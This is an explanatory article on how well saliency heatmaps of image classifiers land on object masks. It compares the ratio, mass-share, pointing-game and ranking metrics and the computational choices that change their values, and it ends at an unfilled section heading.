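# Measuring Whether Saliency Maps Fall on the Object: Foreground-to-Background Attention Ratios and Their Limits

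## Heatmaps, object masks and why they are compared

A saliency map, also called a heatmap or an attribution map, is an array that scores each pixel or patch of an image by its importance to a model's output. Computer-vision researchers use these maps to find out which parts of a photograph matter to an image classifier. An attribution method is a procedure that produces such a map. An object mask is an array of the same size, with 1 on the object's pixels and 0 on the background. Comparing the map with the mask gives one number per image, which a program can compute for a whole dataset without anyone looking at the pictures.

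In *Where is the Model Looking At?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and drew heatmaps for the classifiers. For a photograph of an Indigo Bunting, the high values fell on the leaves and branches around the bird. Xu and colleagues attributed this to the data. Nearly every bird in the collection appears in its habitat, such as forest or ocean, so the background helps to predict the species. They argued that a network that had learned this association would do worse on a bird in the sky or on the water.

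"Looking" is a figure of speech here, because a classifier takes in every pixel at once. The literal claim is that the model relies on the bird or on the branches, and its reliance on either is how much its output would change if that part of the image changed.

Xu and colleagues quantified their heatmaps by taking a mask of each bird and dividing the mean score on the bird by the mean score on the background. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) analysed about 26,000 photographs in ten classes from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images, using the difference between the two means instead of the ratio. They sorted the photographs by this difference and inspected the bottom of the list, where they found birds with the heat on twigs, branches and feeders, and ships with the heat on the water.

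The two papers use the score differently. Moayeri and colleagues used low scores to select photographs, which a person then inspected. Xu and colleagues compared average scores before and after a change to the training, and took the higher average as evidence that the networks had shifted from the background to the bird. Comparing averages does not include this manual check, so the conclusion depends much more on what the score means.

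### How a heatmap is made

Attribution methods do not all compute the same quantity. Below, S is the score the network gives to one class, x is the image, and xᵢ is the value of one pixel in one colour channel.

The gradient method measures how strongly the score S would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. If S were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is more complicated, but close to any given image it can be approximated by a weighted sum whose weights are the derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes all of these derivatives in a single backward pass. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest absolute value.

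Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, giving xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains that this is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. Like the gradient alone, it can give a score of 0 to an input that affects the output. For example, suppose a toy network has one input, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the derivative is 0, so both methods score the input at 0, even though setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

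Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this toy network to motivate Integrated Gradients. Their method needs a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually an all-black one. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

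In the toy case, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the input receives a score of 1, which is the entire change in output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and completeness can be used to check that it took enough steps. Because the average slope is multiplied by the distance from the baseline, a pixel with exactly the baseline's colour scores zero, however the network uses it.

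Layer-wise relevance propagation instead treats the output score as "relevance" and passes it back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total the same at every layer. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines the method by constraints and leaves the exact rule open, so two people can apply it to the same network and get different maps. In the paper's basic rule, a neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 2, they receive 3 and −1. Positive relevance at a pixel counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. Shrikumar and colleagues also proved that the basic rule gives the same result as input times gradient when the network's activation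 functions are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the bias terms.

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works at the last convolutional layer of a network rather than at the pixels. That layer's output is a stack of small grids, called channels, each showing where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of S over each grid to get one weight per channel, takes the weighted sum of the grids, and sets negative totals to zero. It then stretches the result to the size of the photograph. The map is smooth and easy to read but coarse, so the heat from a small bird can spill over its outline onto the branch. Xu and colleagues made their heatmaps this way, as did Moayeri and colleagues.

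Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers a square of the image with a black box, runs the model again, records how much the prediction changed, and moves on to the next square. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive essay from 2022, demonstrates this on a cat-and-dog classifier that had learned to detect a watermark in the corner of the cat pictures. The corner stands out with large boxes but not with small ones, because the method covers one box at a time and doesn't measure the effect of hiding several together. Finer maps also take more computation, since the model has to run again for every box.

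Attention weights belong to a different family, although many papers call any heatmap an "attention map". The Foreground Attention Rate of Xu and colleagues, for example, does not use attention weights. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and, in every layer, updates each patch's representation with an average over all the patches, weighted by the attention weights. The network computes many sets of these weights per layer, and they are not specific to any class. For a photograph of a cat beside a dog, the raw weights are the same whichever animal one wants to explain. They also do not capture every route from input to output. Sundararajan and colleagues called attention alone an incomplete picture in recurrent networks, where a word can also affect the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state. In a transformer, each patch's representation also travels forward through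 connections that bypass the attention step.

### Where the masks come from

The direct way to get a mask is to have a person trace the object. Moayeri and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and let only those whose five trial masks had an average overlap of at least 0.7 with reference masks go on to the tracing stage. Overlap is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover together. As a running check, about 5% of the images they handed out already had reference labels. The average overlap on these was 0.745, so even screened workers' masks differed from the references over about a quarter of the combined area. The workers were tracing attributes such as beaks and wings, and a whole bird is presumably easier to outline.

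Composite images come with an object mask. Waterbirds, a benchmark that recurs throughout this literature, consists of birds cut out of CUB photographs and pasted onto scenes of land or water. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) treats each of its images as a bird layer, a transparency mask and a background, so the background can be replaced without changing the bird. Someone still had to cut the bird out of the original photograph. A simulator removes that step, because the program that renders the scene can record which object produced each pixel.

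Segmentation models, networks that divide an image into regions, can produce masks in large numbers, but they need some human guidance about which region counts as the object. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses 287 hand-labelled masks, drawn patch by patch, to train a detector that separates foreground from background in all the other training images. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes a detector that tries several candidate masks and keeps the one on which a classifier gives the true label the highest probability. This rule could select the background, since a patch of water might predict "waterbird" better than the bird does. In a random sample of 100 Waterbirds images, the detector picked something other than the bird in 5.

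Colour thresholding, the method that takes the least effort, keeps every pixel whose colour falls in a chosen range and discards the rest. It works when nothing else in the scene shares the object's colour. Simonyan and colleagues used a related but more elaborate method. They estimated the object's colours from the pixels in the top 5% of the saliency map and the background's colours from the bottom 30%, then used a standard segmentation algorithm to divide the image by colour. This is reasonable for their aim of locating objects for a competition, but it would be circular to score a heatmap against a mask derived from it.

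Some researchers compare heatmaps with where people look instead of with object masks. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) uses eye-tracking data from 25 people with no knowledge of ornithology. They studied photographs of two similar CUB species to find the differences, then identified which of the two appeared in another photograph. Gaze data like this shows which parts of the bird people looked at, such as the bill or a patch of wing, whereas a mask treats every pixel of the bird equally.

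### Shortcuts

Researchers compare heatmaps with object masks to catch one kind of failure, reliance on a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions of use. The branches around the Indigo Bunting would be one if the network relies on them. Researchers also build shortcuts into datasets on purpose, so that they know in advance what there is to find. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) describes a set of synthetic dog pictures in which companion dogs appear on snow in 90% of the training examples and in jungle in the other 10%, with the proportions reversed for working dogs. A classifier that used only the background would get 90% of the training images right, but it would do no better than chance on a test set with all four combinations in equal numbers.

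Accuracy on familiar data doesn't reveal whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. Google PAIR compared the watermark classifier with a normal one on 50 test images, and the two performed about equally well. On pictures without watermarks, the watermark classifier called nearly every animal a dog. Such a test shows whether a classifier relies on the shortcut, but it requires images without the shortcut, and therefore some idea of what the shortcut is. Often nobody has either. Comparing a heatmap with an object mask requires no new images, which explains much of the method's appeal.

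### The inference

Suppose, then, that someone computes the score for a bird classifier and it comes out high. The heat is on the birds. It is tempting to conclude that the classifier recognises birds by looking at birds, and the argument behind that conclusion has three premises:

1. The heatmap shows what drives the model's output.
2. The mask marks what ought to drive it.
3. Being inside the mask identifies which property of the object the model uses.

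Therefore a high score shows that the model uses the object as intended.

Papers seldom state this argument in full, but its parts are easy to find. Simonyan and colleagues introduced the gradient map as a ranking of pixels by their influence on the class score, which is the first premise applied to one method. They added that one can expect the highest-ranked pixels to lie on the object. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss scoring a map by the percentage of attribution inside a hand-drawn box. They grant that for most objects one would expect the object's own pixels to matter most, which is roughly the second premise, but they add that context sometimes contributes too.

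The third premise is the easiest to overlook, because a heatmap cannot show it. An Indigo Bunting's blue color, outline, feather texture and size in the frame are all carried by the same pixels. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, distinguishes where a model focuses from what it perceives, and argues that current attribution methods reveal only the "where". "Uses the object as intended" is a claim about the "what". If someone wants a classifier to tell species apart by plumage and bill, one that goes by size does not meet that aim, even if all the heat falls on the bird.

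The conclusion depends on all three premises. Any one of them can fail while the other two hold, so each has its own test below.

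## Ratios and shares of attention on the object

The Foreground Attention Rate of Xu and colleagues is the ratio, r, of the mean saliency on the object to the mean on the background. If Aᵢ is the saliency of pixel i, and Mᵢ is 1 on the object and 0 on the background, then

r = (Σ AᵢMᵢ / Σ Mᵢ) ÷ (Σ Aᵢ(1 − Mᵢ) / Σ (1 − Mᵢ))

They first considered adding up the saliency inside the mask, but gave two reasons against it. A map with high values everywhere would get a high total without singling out the object. Networks also produce maps on different scales, so a value of 0.5 may be high for one network and ordinary for another. The ratio avoids both problems, because a uniform map gets r = 1, and multiplying the whole map by a constant scales both means equally and leaves r unchanged. Without dividing by area, a uniform map would get a ratio of 1 to 9 for an object covering 10% of the image and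 3 to 2 for one covering 60%.

Multiplying every pixel in a map by the same positive number leaves r unchanged, but adding the same number to every pixel can change it. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that neither the scale nor the density of a map affects r therefore holds for multiplication only. If the object averages 0.4 and the background 0.1, r is 4. Adding 0.1 to every pixel lowers r to 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5, although the differences between pixels stay the same.

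In 2020 they measured r on CUB for five networks, before and after a change to the training. After the change, the networks learned to predict the bird's attributes, such as belly colour and wing shape, together with its species.

| Network | r before | r after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3.36 | 5.27 | 68.33% | 71.05% |
| ResNet18 | 3.44 | 5.39 | 75.35% | 77.58% |
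| ResNet50 | 3.70 | 6.04 | 83.27% | 83.96% |
| PnasNet5 | 3.95 | 6.35 | 84.60% | 85.10% |
| DFL | 3.89 | 6.21 | 85.82% | 86.17% |

The ratio r rose by 57% to 63% in every network, while accuracy rose by 0.35 to 2.72 percentage points. ResNet50 had the largest relative rise in r but gained only 0.69 points in accuracy. This small gain isn't evidence against the method, since habitat helps networks classify CUB's own test photographs, and a network that stopped using it could lose accuracy there.

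Xu and colleagues' explanation for the rise is less secure. They reasoned that the background carries no information about an attribute such as wing shape, so learning attributes should shift the network's attention to the bird. But they gave every photograph of a species the same attribute labels, so a background that helps predict the species also helps predict its attributes.

They also believed that theirs was the first quantitative measure of how concentrated an attention map is, but *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) had already defined almost the same ratio, inverted. Its "outside-inside relevance ratio" takes the positive scores from layer-wise relevance propagation and divides their mean outside the object's bounding box by their mean inside it. A high value indicates that the classifier uses a lot of context. If we ignore the differences due to using boxes and only positive scores,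 an r of 4 corresponds to an outside-inside ratio of 0.25.

### The share of saliency on the object

A more common measure is the mass share, m, the fraction of all the saliency in the image that falls inside the mask:

m = Σ AᵢMᵢ / Σ Aᵢ

This measure has had several names since Sundararajan and colleagues discussed a version with boxes in 2017. *Score-CAM* (2019) adapted it from the pointing game, which tests whether the single highest pixel lies in the object's box. *Score-CAM* instead counted all the "energy" in the box and called the measure the energy-based pointing game. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) shortens the name to Energy Game.

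*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduced the name relevance mass accuracy for the same fraction, measured on exact masks instead of boxes. Baer (2026) credits the measure to them in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for testing attribution methods on time series. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) uses a fourth name, attribution localization, and cites a 2020 paper by Kohlbrenner and colleagues that compared methods by the share of relevance inside bounding boxes.

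The term "accuracy" suits Arras and colleagues' purpose. They used rendered scenes of coloured shapes on a plain grey surface, and a network that answers questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The surface is the same in every scene and carries no information about the answer, so saliency on it counts against the attribution method. In a photograph of a bird on a branch, a low share of saliency on the bird might instead accurately describe a network that uses the branch.

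Unlike r, the mass share depends directly on the size of the object. A uniform map puts 10% of its saliency on an object covering 10% of the image and 60% on one covering 60%. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) encountered this effect with voltage signals in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Their masks mark the stretch of a signal that contains a disturbance, such as a spike or a sag. For one network, the mean share was 0.61 over all 15 kinds of disturbance. Eight of these kinds fill most of the signal, so almost any map gets a high share on them. The mean over the other seven was 0.17.

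Object size also complicates comparisons between datasets. *Score-CAM* reports that over 60% of its maps' energy falls inside the boxes, while *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) reports 51% for the same method on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. These figures are comparable only if the boxes cover similar areas in both sets. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the best method's share falls from 0.711 on ImageNet photographs to 0.459 on Pascal VOC, another collection of labelled photographs. The best competing method's share falls from 0.644 to 0.413, which suggests that much of the drop comes from the images.

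### Converting between the measures

Given the area fraction p, the share of the image that the object covers, r and m determine each other. Let b be the average saliency of a background pixel. The average object pixel then has saliency rb. Taking the area of the image as 1, the object holds a total of p × rb and the background holds (1 − p) × b. Dividing the object's total by the sum of the two cancels b:

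m = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

The same relation is easier to use as odds:

m / (1 − m) = r × p / (1 − p)

Xu and colleagues found an r of about 3.4 for AlexNet and ResNet18 before the change. If an object covers 10% of the image, the ratio of object area to background area is 1 to 9. Multiplying the object's side by 3.4 gives a saliency ratio of 3.4 to 9, so 27% of the saliency is on the object. If the object covers 30%, the areas are 3 to 7 and the saliency is 10.2 to 7, so 59% is on the object. An average object pixel can therefore have more than three times the saliency of an average background pixel while nearly three quarters of the total is on the background.

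Conversely, a share of 51% corresponds to an r of 1.6 if the box covers 40% of the image and 5.9 if it covers 15%. Readers therefore cannot recover r from a paper that reports only the mean share. Reporting the mean area as well would not be enough, because the formula is not linear in p.

Some researchers divide a region's mean saliency by the mean of the whole image instead of the mean of the background. For an object that holds a fraction m of the saliency on a fraction p of the pixels, this measure equals m / p. Like r, it is 1 for a uniform map, but it cannot exceed 1/p because m cannot exceed 1. This limit is 10 for an object covering 10% of the image and 3.3 for one covering 30%. The limit exists because the image mean includes the object's own pixels, so a larger object raises the denominator more.

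Kobs and Hotho (2022), in *On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning*, wanted a score that they could compare across objects of different sizes. They studied networks that place similar images close together, which shops can use to find a product from a photograph. They asked for a score of 1 when all the saliency is on the object and 0 when the map is uniform, and arrived at

score = (m − p) / (1 − p)

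The numerator is the share on the object beyond what a uniform map would put there, and the denominator is the largest possible excess. Substituting the formula for m gives p(r − 1) / (1 + p(r − 1)). The normalisation fixes the scores of uniform and perfect maps, but scores in between still depend on the object's size through p. The table holds r at 3.4 and changes only the area.

| Area of the object (p) | Mass share (m) | Region mean / image mean (m / p) | Ceiling (1 / p) | Size-normalised score |
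|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 3.0 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 27% | 2.7 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 59% | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.42 |
| 60% | 84% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.59 |

As the object grows, the mass share and the size-normalised score rise, and the ratio of region mean to image mean falls. A comparison of a close-up of a bird with a distant one could therefore show that the heatmap improved, got worse or stayed the same, depending on the measure. None of the measures is wrong, but they hold different things constant. Of these measures, only r compares a typical object pixel with a typical background pixel regardless of how many there are of each.

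The lowest possible size-normalised score also depends on the object's size. When no saliency falls on the object, the score is −p / (1 − p). That is −0.11 for an object covering 10% of the image and −1.5 for one covering 60%. Kobs and Hotho give the range as minus infinity to 1, which is correct across all possible objects, but each object has a finite minimum. A map that completely misses a large object can therefore lower an average score much more than one that misses a small object.

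On CUB, their ordinary networks had mean scores of 0.24–0.26, and networks trained with replaced backgrounds had 0.30–0.33. On product photographs, the means rose from 0.07–0.13 to 0.26–0.31. A positive score shows only that the object has more saliency per pixel than the background. For example, if a bird covers 20% of the photograph, a score of 0.25 means a mass share of 0.40, with the other 60% of the saliency on the background. The lack of negative means therefore doesn't support Kobs and Hotho's conclusion that even the ordinary networks focus on the foreground "for the most part".

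Baer's package includes another alternative, adapted from eye-tracking research. It subtracts the map's mean from every value, divides by the map's standard deviation, and averages the results inside the mask. This average stays the same if the map is multiplied by a positive constant or a constant is added to it. It depends on how much the scores vary within the object and within the background, so it can't be calculated from r alone.

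### Choices that change the number

All these formulas require a map with one non-negative value per pixel. Many attribution methods don't produce one, and the steps that convert their output into such a map can change the score a lot.

A researcher can drop negative scores, take their absolute values or keep their signs. Suppose the scores on the object add up to +6 and −2, and those on the background to +3 and −3. Keeping only the positive scores puts 6 out of 9 on the object, or 67%. Taking absolute values gives 8 out of 14, or 57%. Adding the scores with their signs gives 4 out of 4, or 100%, because the background's scores cancel. If the background had +3 and −5, the signed share would be 200%, which is impossible for a share. Positive scores are suited to measuring evidence for the class, and absolute scores to measuring influence in either direction. *Analyzing Classifiers* uses positive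 scores and Chen and colleagues use absolute ones, so their figures measure different things.

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* also describes a "Positive Percentage", which divides the positive scores by the absolute scores, counting only those inside the box. In the example this is 6 out of 8, or 75%. It would stay at 75% however much saliency lay on the background, so it doesn't measure where the saliency falls.

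Colour raises a similar problem. If a pixel's scores for red, green and blue are +3, −2 and −1, their sum is 0, the sum of their absolute values is 6, and the sum of the positive ones is 3. Arras and colleagues found no agreement in the literature on how to combine the channels. They tried ten ways and reported the best result for each attribution method and each measure. They did the same with the methods' other settings. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, they tried five noise levels and four sample sizes as well as the ten ways of combining colours. Grad-CAM has a single non-negative channel, so there was nothing to combine. Reporting the best of many attempts favours methods with more settings. As Arras and colleagues acknowledge, it also isn't possible in ordinary use, where nobody knows in advance which map is right.

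Grad-CAM has its own difficulty: its coarse grid has to be enlarged to the size of the photograph, and the mass share depends on how this is done. Suppose all the saliency is in one cell and the object fills exactly that cell. Copying the cell's value to every pixel beneath it gives a mass share of 100%. Arras and colleagues instead use bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells so that the value falls steadily from the centre of the cell to the centres of the cells around it. Three quarters of the saliency then stays within the cell's width, and three quarters of that within its height, so the mass share drops to 56% even though the network and the grid are the same.

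Rescaling a map can change r. After enlarging a map, *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* rescales it so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, which requires subtracting the lowest value from every pixel. If the object averages 0.4, the background 0.1 and the lowest value is 0.05, the subtraction raises r from 4 to 7. Rescaling changes r for a map of attention weights, which are all positive, but not for a Grad-CAM map that already contains zeros.

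Sharpening a map also raises r. If every object pixel has a score of 3.4 and every background pixel a score of 1, squaring the map raises r from 3.4 to 11.6 without changing the ranking of the pixels. For an object covering 10% of the image, the mass share rises from 27% to 56%. Arras and colleagues include squared gradients among the variants they tried.

*Playing the Network Backward* varies one setting of a relevance-propagation method, a "temperature" that controls how strongly relevance follows the dominant routes back through the network. On one vision transformer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised the mean mass share from 0.461 to 0.723. The network itself stayed the same, so the increase cannot reflect a change in what the network relies on. The version tuned to agree with the masks also did worse than the untuned one in a test that removed the highest-scoring pixels first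 and measured how far the output fell. Switching methods changed the share by about as much as changing the temperature. On the same transformer, the mean share was 0.411 for the plain gradient and 0.644 for the best conventional relevance-propagation method.

Xu and colleagues used one attribution method throughout, so their results don't reflect differences between methods, but the change in training could still have made the Grad-CAM maps sharper. They noticed that saliency moved within the object as well as onto it, away from the outline in the case of an aeroplane and towards the bill and belly in the case of an albatross. A rise in r alone does not show whether a network relies less on the background or its maps have become more peaked.

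A few extreme pixels can also decide the result. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) rejected the mass share because the basic gradient map scored best by that measure on the ResNet-50 network, where a handful of pixels with extreme scores dominated the sum. If an object covers 10% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels and every pixel has a score of 1, the mass share is 10% and r is 1. If ten of the object's pixels instead have a score of 5,000, those ten, out of about 50,000, raise the mass share to 55% and r to 11. The eye-tracking measure in Baer's package gives this map only 0.13, because the same ten pixels inflate the standard deviation. A map spread evenly over the same object gets 3.0, even though its r is only 3.4.

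The opposite problem is a denominator close to zero. Because Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, a background can have no saliency. The mass share is then 1, but r has no finite value. If the whole map is zero, both measures are undefined, so Chen and colleagues restrict the mass share to maps with a non-zero total. *Learning to Evaluate Performance of Multi-modal Semantic Localization* (2022), which scores systems for finding the part of an aerial image that matches a description, divides the total inside the target boxes by the total outside. It adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero, and a separate term to correct for size.

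Such a constant prevents an error message but does not produce a meaningful ratio. In standard double-precision arithmetic, the rounding limit is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a total of 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside gives a ratio in the quadrillions. A larger constant reduces the ratio but makes it depend on the scale of the map. For example, with object and background means of 0.5 and 0.001, r is 500. Adding 0.01 to the denominator lowers it to 45, but multiplying the map by 100 before adding the same constant gives 455.

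Finally, the score depends on whether the object is outlined with a box or a pixel mask. *Analyzing Classifiers* gives the example of an aeroplane taking off, whose slanted body leaves much of its box filled with sky. Saliency on that sky then counts as saliency on the aeroplane. *Playing the Network Backward* uses pixel masks to avoid this, and *Score-CAM*, which used boxes, acknowledges that masks would be more accurate.

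### Averaging over images

The arithmetic mean is a poor way to combine per-image ratios across a dataset, because whether it favours the object or the background can depend on which is the numerator. Suppose one image has r = 0.5, so that the background has twice the saliency per pixel, and another has r = 8. The mean is 4.25, which suggests that the object receives over four times as much saliency per pixel as the background. Dividing background by object instead, as *Analyzing Classifiers* does, gives ratios of 2 and 0.125 for the same two heatmaps. Their mean is 1.06, which suggests that the background receives slightly more.

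The same effect occurs with any set of positive ratios that are not all equal, since the mean of r multiplied by the mean of 1/r is then greater than 1. This happens because images that favour the background have ratios between 0 and 1, while images that favour the object can have any ratio above 1, so the second group dominates the mean.

Taking logarithms removes the asymmetry, because the logarithms of 8 and 1/8 are the same distance from zero, on opposite sides. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which for 0.5 and 8 is √(0.5 × 8), or 2. Inverting both ratios gives a mean of 1/2, so either way the object averages twice the background's saliency per pixel. But the logarithm has no finite value when r is zero or infinite, and clipped Grad-CAM maps can produce both. Dropping those images would bias the result, because their saliency lies entirely on one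 side of the outline.

The median is less affected by such cases. It depends only on the order of the images, so an infinite ratio has the same effect as any other very high one. With an odd number of images, taking the reciprocal of every ratio also gives the reciprocal of the median. With an even number, the median is usually calculated as the mean of the two middle values, so the mean's problem with reciprocals returns on a smaller scale. With only two images, the median is the same as the mean, so it is again 4.25.

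The median and the geometric mean can also disagree, because the median describes a typical image while the geometric mean depends on the size of every ratio. For ratios of 0.5, 0.5 and 8, the median is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 1.26. Two of the three images favour the background by a factor of 2, and the third favours the object by a factor of 8. The median and the proportion of images with ratios below 1 are more useful for finding out whether a classifier often ignores the object.

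Another option is to average the object means and the background means separately, then divide. This gives more weight to images whose maps have larger values. Suppose the first image has an object mean of 0.1 and a background mean of 0.2, and the second has 0.8 and 0.1. The result is 0.45 / 0.15, or 3. Multiplying the first map by 10 changes neither image's own ratio, but it lowers the combined result to 0.86. The combined result therefore depends on the scale of each map, which using a ratio was partly meant to avoid.

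The mass share and the size-normalised score have an upper limit of 1, which limits how much a single image can raise their means. Individual images can still differ widely from the mean. Kobs and Hotho report a mean score of 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.16 for one of their networks on product photographs. If that deviation is across images and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about a third of the photographs have more saliency per pixel on the background than on the product.

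Xu and colleagues give one ratio per network without stating how they combined the ratios of individual photographs. If it is an arithmetic mean, a rise from 3.4 to 5.4 could come from a moderate gain on most birds or a very large gain on a few. For example, if 100 photographs all started at 3.4 and five rose to 43.4 because their backgrounds lost nearly all their saliency, the mean would rise to 5.4 and the geometric mean to 3.9, while the median would stay at 3.4.

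## Scores based on the peak, the ranking and the overlap

The ratio r and the mass share use the value of every pixel, so a few extreme pixels can determine either of them. Of the other localisation metrics, some depend only on the map's highest pixel, some only on the order of the pixels from highest to lowest, and some only on which pixels exceed a threshold.

### The highest pixel

Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). It counts a hit if the highest pixel of the heatmap lies on any object of the target class, and a miss otherwise. The accuracy for a class is hits divided by hits plus misses, and the reported figure is usually the mean over classes.

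The score depends only on the position of one pixel. A heatmap that peaks on the bird's eye gets a hit even if 95% of its saliency is on the branches. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) reports that RISE, which averages many random masks according to how well the network recognises what each one leaves visible, beat the paper's own method at the pointing game. RISE's maps were too diffuse to do well on tests that delete or insert pixels in order of saliency, but a diffuse map can still peak in the right place.

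A pointing-game score also means little without knowing how easy the photographs are. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, included a baseline that ignores both the network and the image and always points at the centre. These are some of their results for VGG16, a convolutional network, in percent:

| Method | COCO, all | COCO, difficult | VOC, all | VOC, difficult |
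|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 27.8 | 19.5 | 69.6 | 42.4 |
| Deconvolution | 30.7 | 23.0 | 67.5 | 44.2 |
| Gradient | 37.7 | 31.4 | 76.3 | 56.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.2 | 49.0 | 86.6 | 74.0 |
| Their own method | 51.5 | 45.9 | 88.0 | 76.1 |

COCO here is the 2014 validation set of about 50,000 photographs of everyday scenes, and VOC is the 2007 test set of 4,952 photographs. Deconvolution is a variant of the gradient method that uses a different rule to pass signals back through the network. Fong and colleagues' method searches for a small region that preserves the class score when the rest of the image is blurred.

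On the full COCO set, the gradient scores 37.7, only 9.9 points more than always pointing at the centre of the image. The centre misses 72.2% of the time, so the gradient achieves 14% of the possible improvement over it, and Grad-CAM achieves 37%. On VOC, the gradient's lead over the centre shrinks to 6.7 points, although its score is about twice as high, at 76.3. Deconvolution scores lower than the centre on VOC. Much of the difference between the two datasets comes from the photographs and their annotation. COCO's objects are smaller, and *There and Back Again* (2020), which uses the same benchmark, notes that VOC marks objects with boxes and COCO with outlines.

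The "difficult" subsets reduce the advantage of pointing at the centre by including only cases in which the class covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. On VOC's difficult subset, the score for pointing at the centre drops by 27 points and Grad-CAM's by less than 13, so the gap between them widens from 17 points to about 32.

However, a method can score below the centre baseline and still carry information, because a randomly chosen point would hit an object in proportion to its area, which is normally less often than the centre does. Beating the centre doesn't show that a map depends on the trained network, since any program that finds objects could do that. A miss is also ambiguous. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) points out that the game measures agreement with the human annotator, not with the classifier.

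Implementation details also affect the scores. Fong and colleagues' method produces on-or-off masks, which have no highest pixel, so they added up masks of several sizes and blurred the total to create one. They chose smaller masks for COCO than for VOC. TorchRay, the software library they released with the paper, averages accuracy across all the dataset's classes. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) reports that when a small sample of images lacks a class, TorchRay counts that class as 0%. If a sample contained only 15 of VOC's 20 classes, a perfect method would score 75%.

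One extension of the pointing game, described in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), takes the highest pixels that together hold a chosen percentage of the total saliency and counts a hit only if they all lie inside the box. Repeating this for many percentages gives a curve, and the ordinary pointing game gives only the leftmost point of that curve. The curves of two methods can cross. In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), a sharpened version of Grad-CAM was more accurate at percentages below 67, and the paper's own method was more accurate from there on.

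### The order of the pixels

Arras and colleagues, who named relevance mass accuracy, also defined relevance rank accuracy. For an object of K pixels, this is the fraction of the map's K highest-valued pixels that lie on the object. A random ordering scores p on average, where p is the fraction of the image area that the object covers. Top-k intersection is similar but uses the same k for every image. If k is 1,000, a map can score at most 50% on an object of 500 pixels.

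Both scores ignore the pixels' values. Squaring a map, which raised r from 3.4 to 11.6 in an earlier example, doesn't change either score, and neither does adding a constant. The scores also ignore the order within the top K and everything below it. Ties are a problem when a map has fewer than K pixels above zero, as a clipped Grad-CAM map often does, because the remaining places in the top K go to whichever zeros the sorting routine puts first.

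The area under the ROC curve uses the whole ranking. It equals the probability that a random object pixel scores higher than a random background pixel, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a uniform map, whatever the size of the object. The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision, the fraction of selected pixels that lie on the object, as the selection grows to include the whole object. Its chance level is about p. Baer's package offers both and can correct them for mask size.

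The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves can differ greatly when the object is small. Suppose an object covers 1.4% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, or about 700 pixels. The map ranks one patch, covering 5% of the background, above the whole object, and the object above everything else. The area under the ROC curve is then 0.95, which looks excellent. But about 2,470 background pixels rank above the object, so relevance rank accuracy is 0 and the area under the precision-recall curve is about 0.12.

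### Do larger models score higher?

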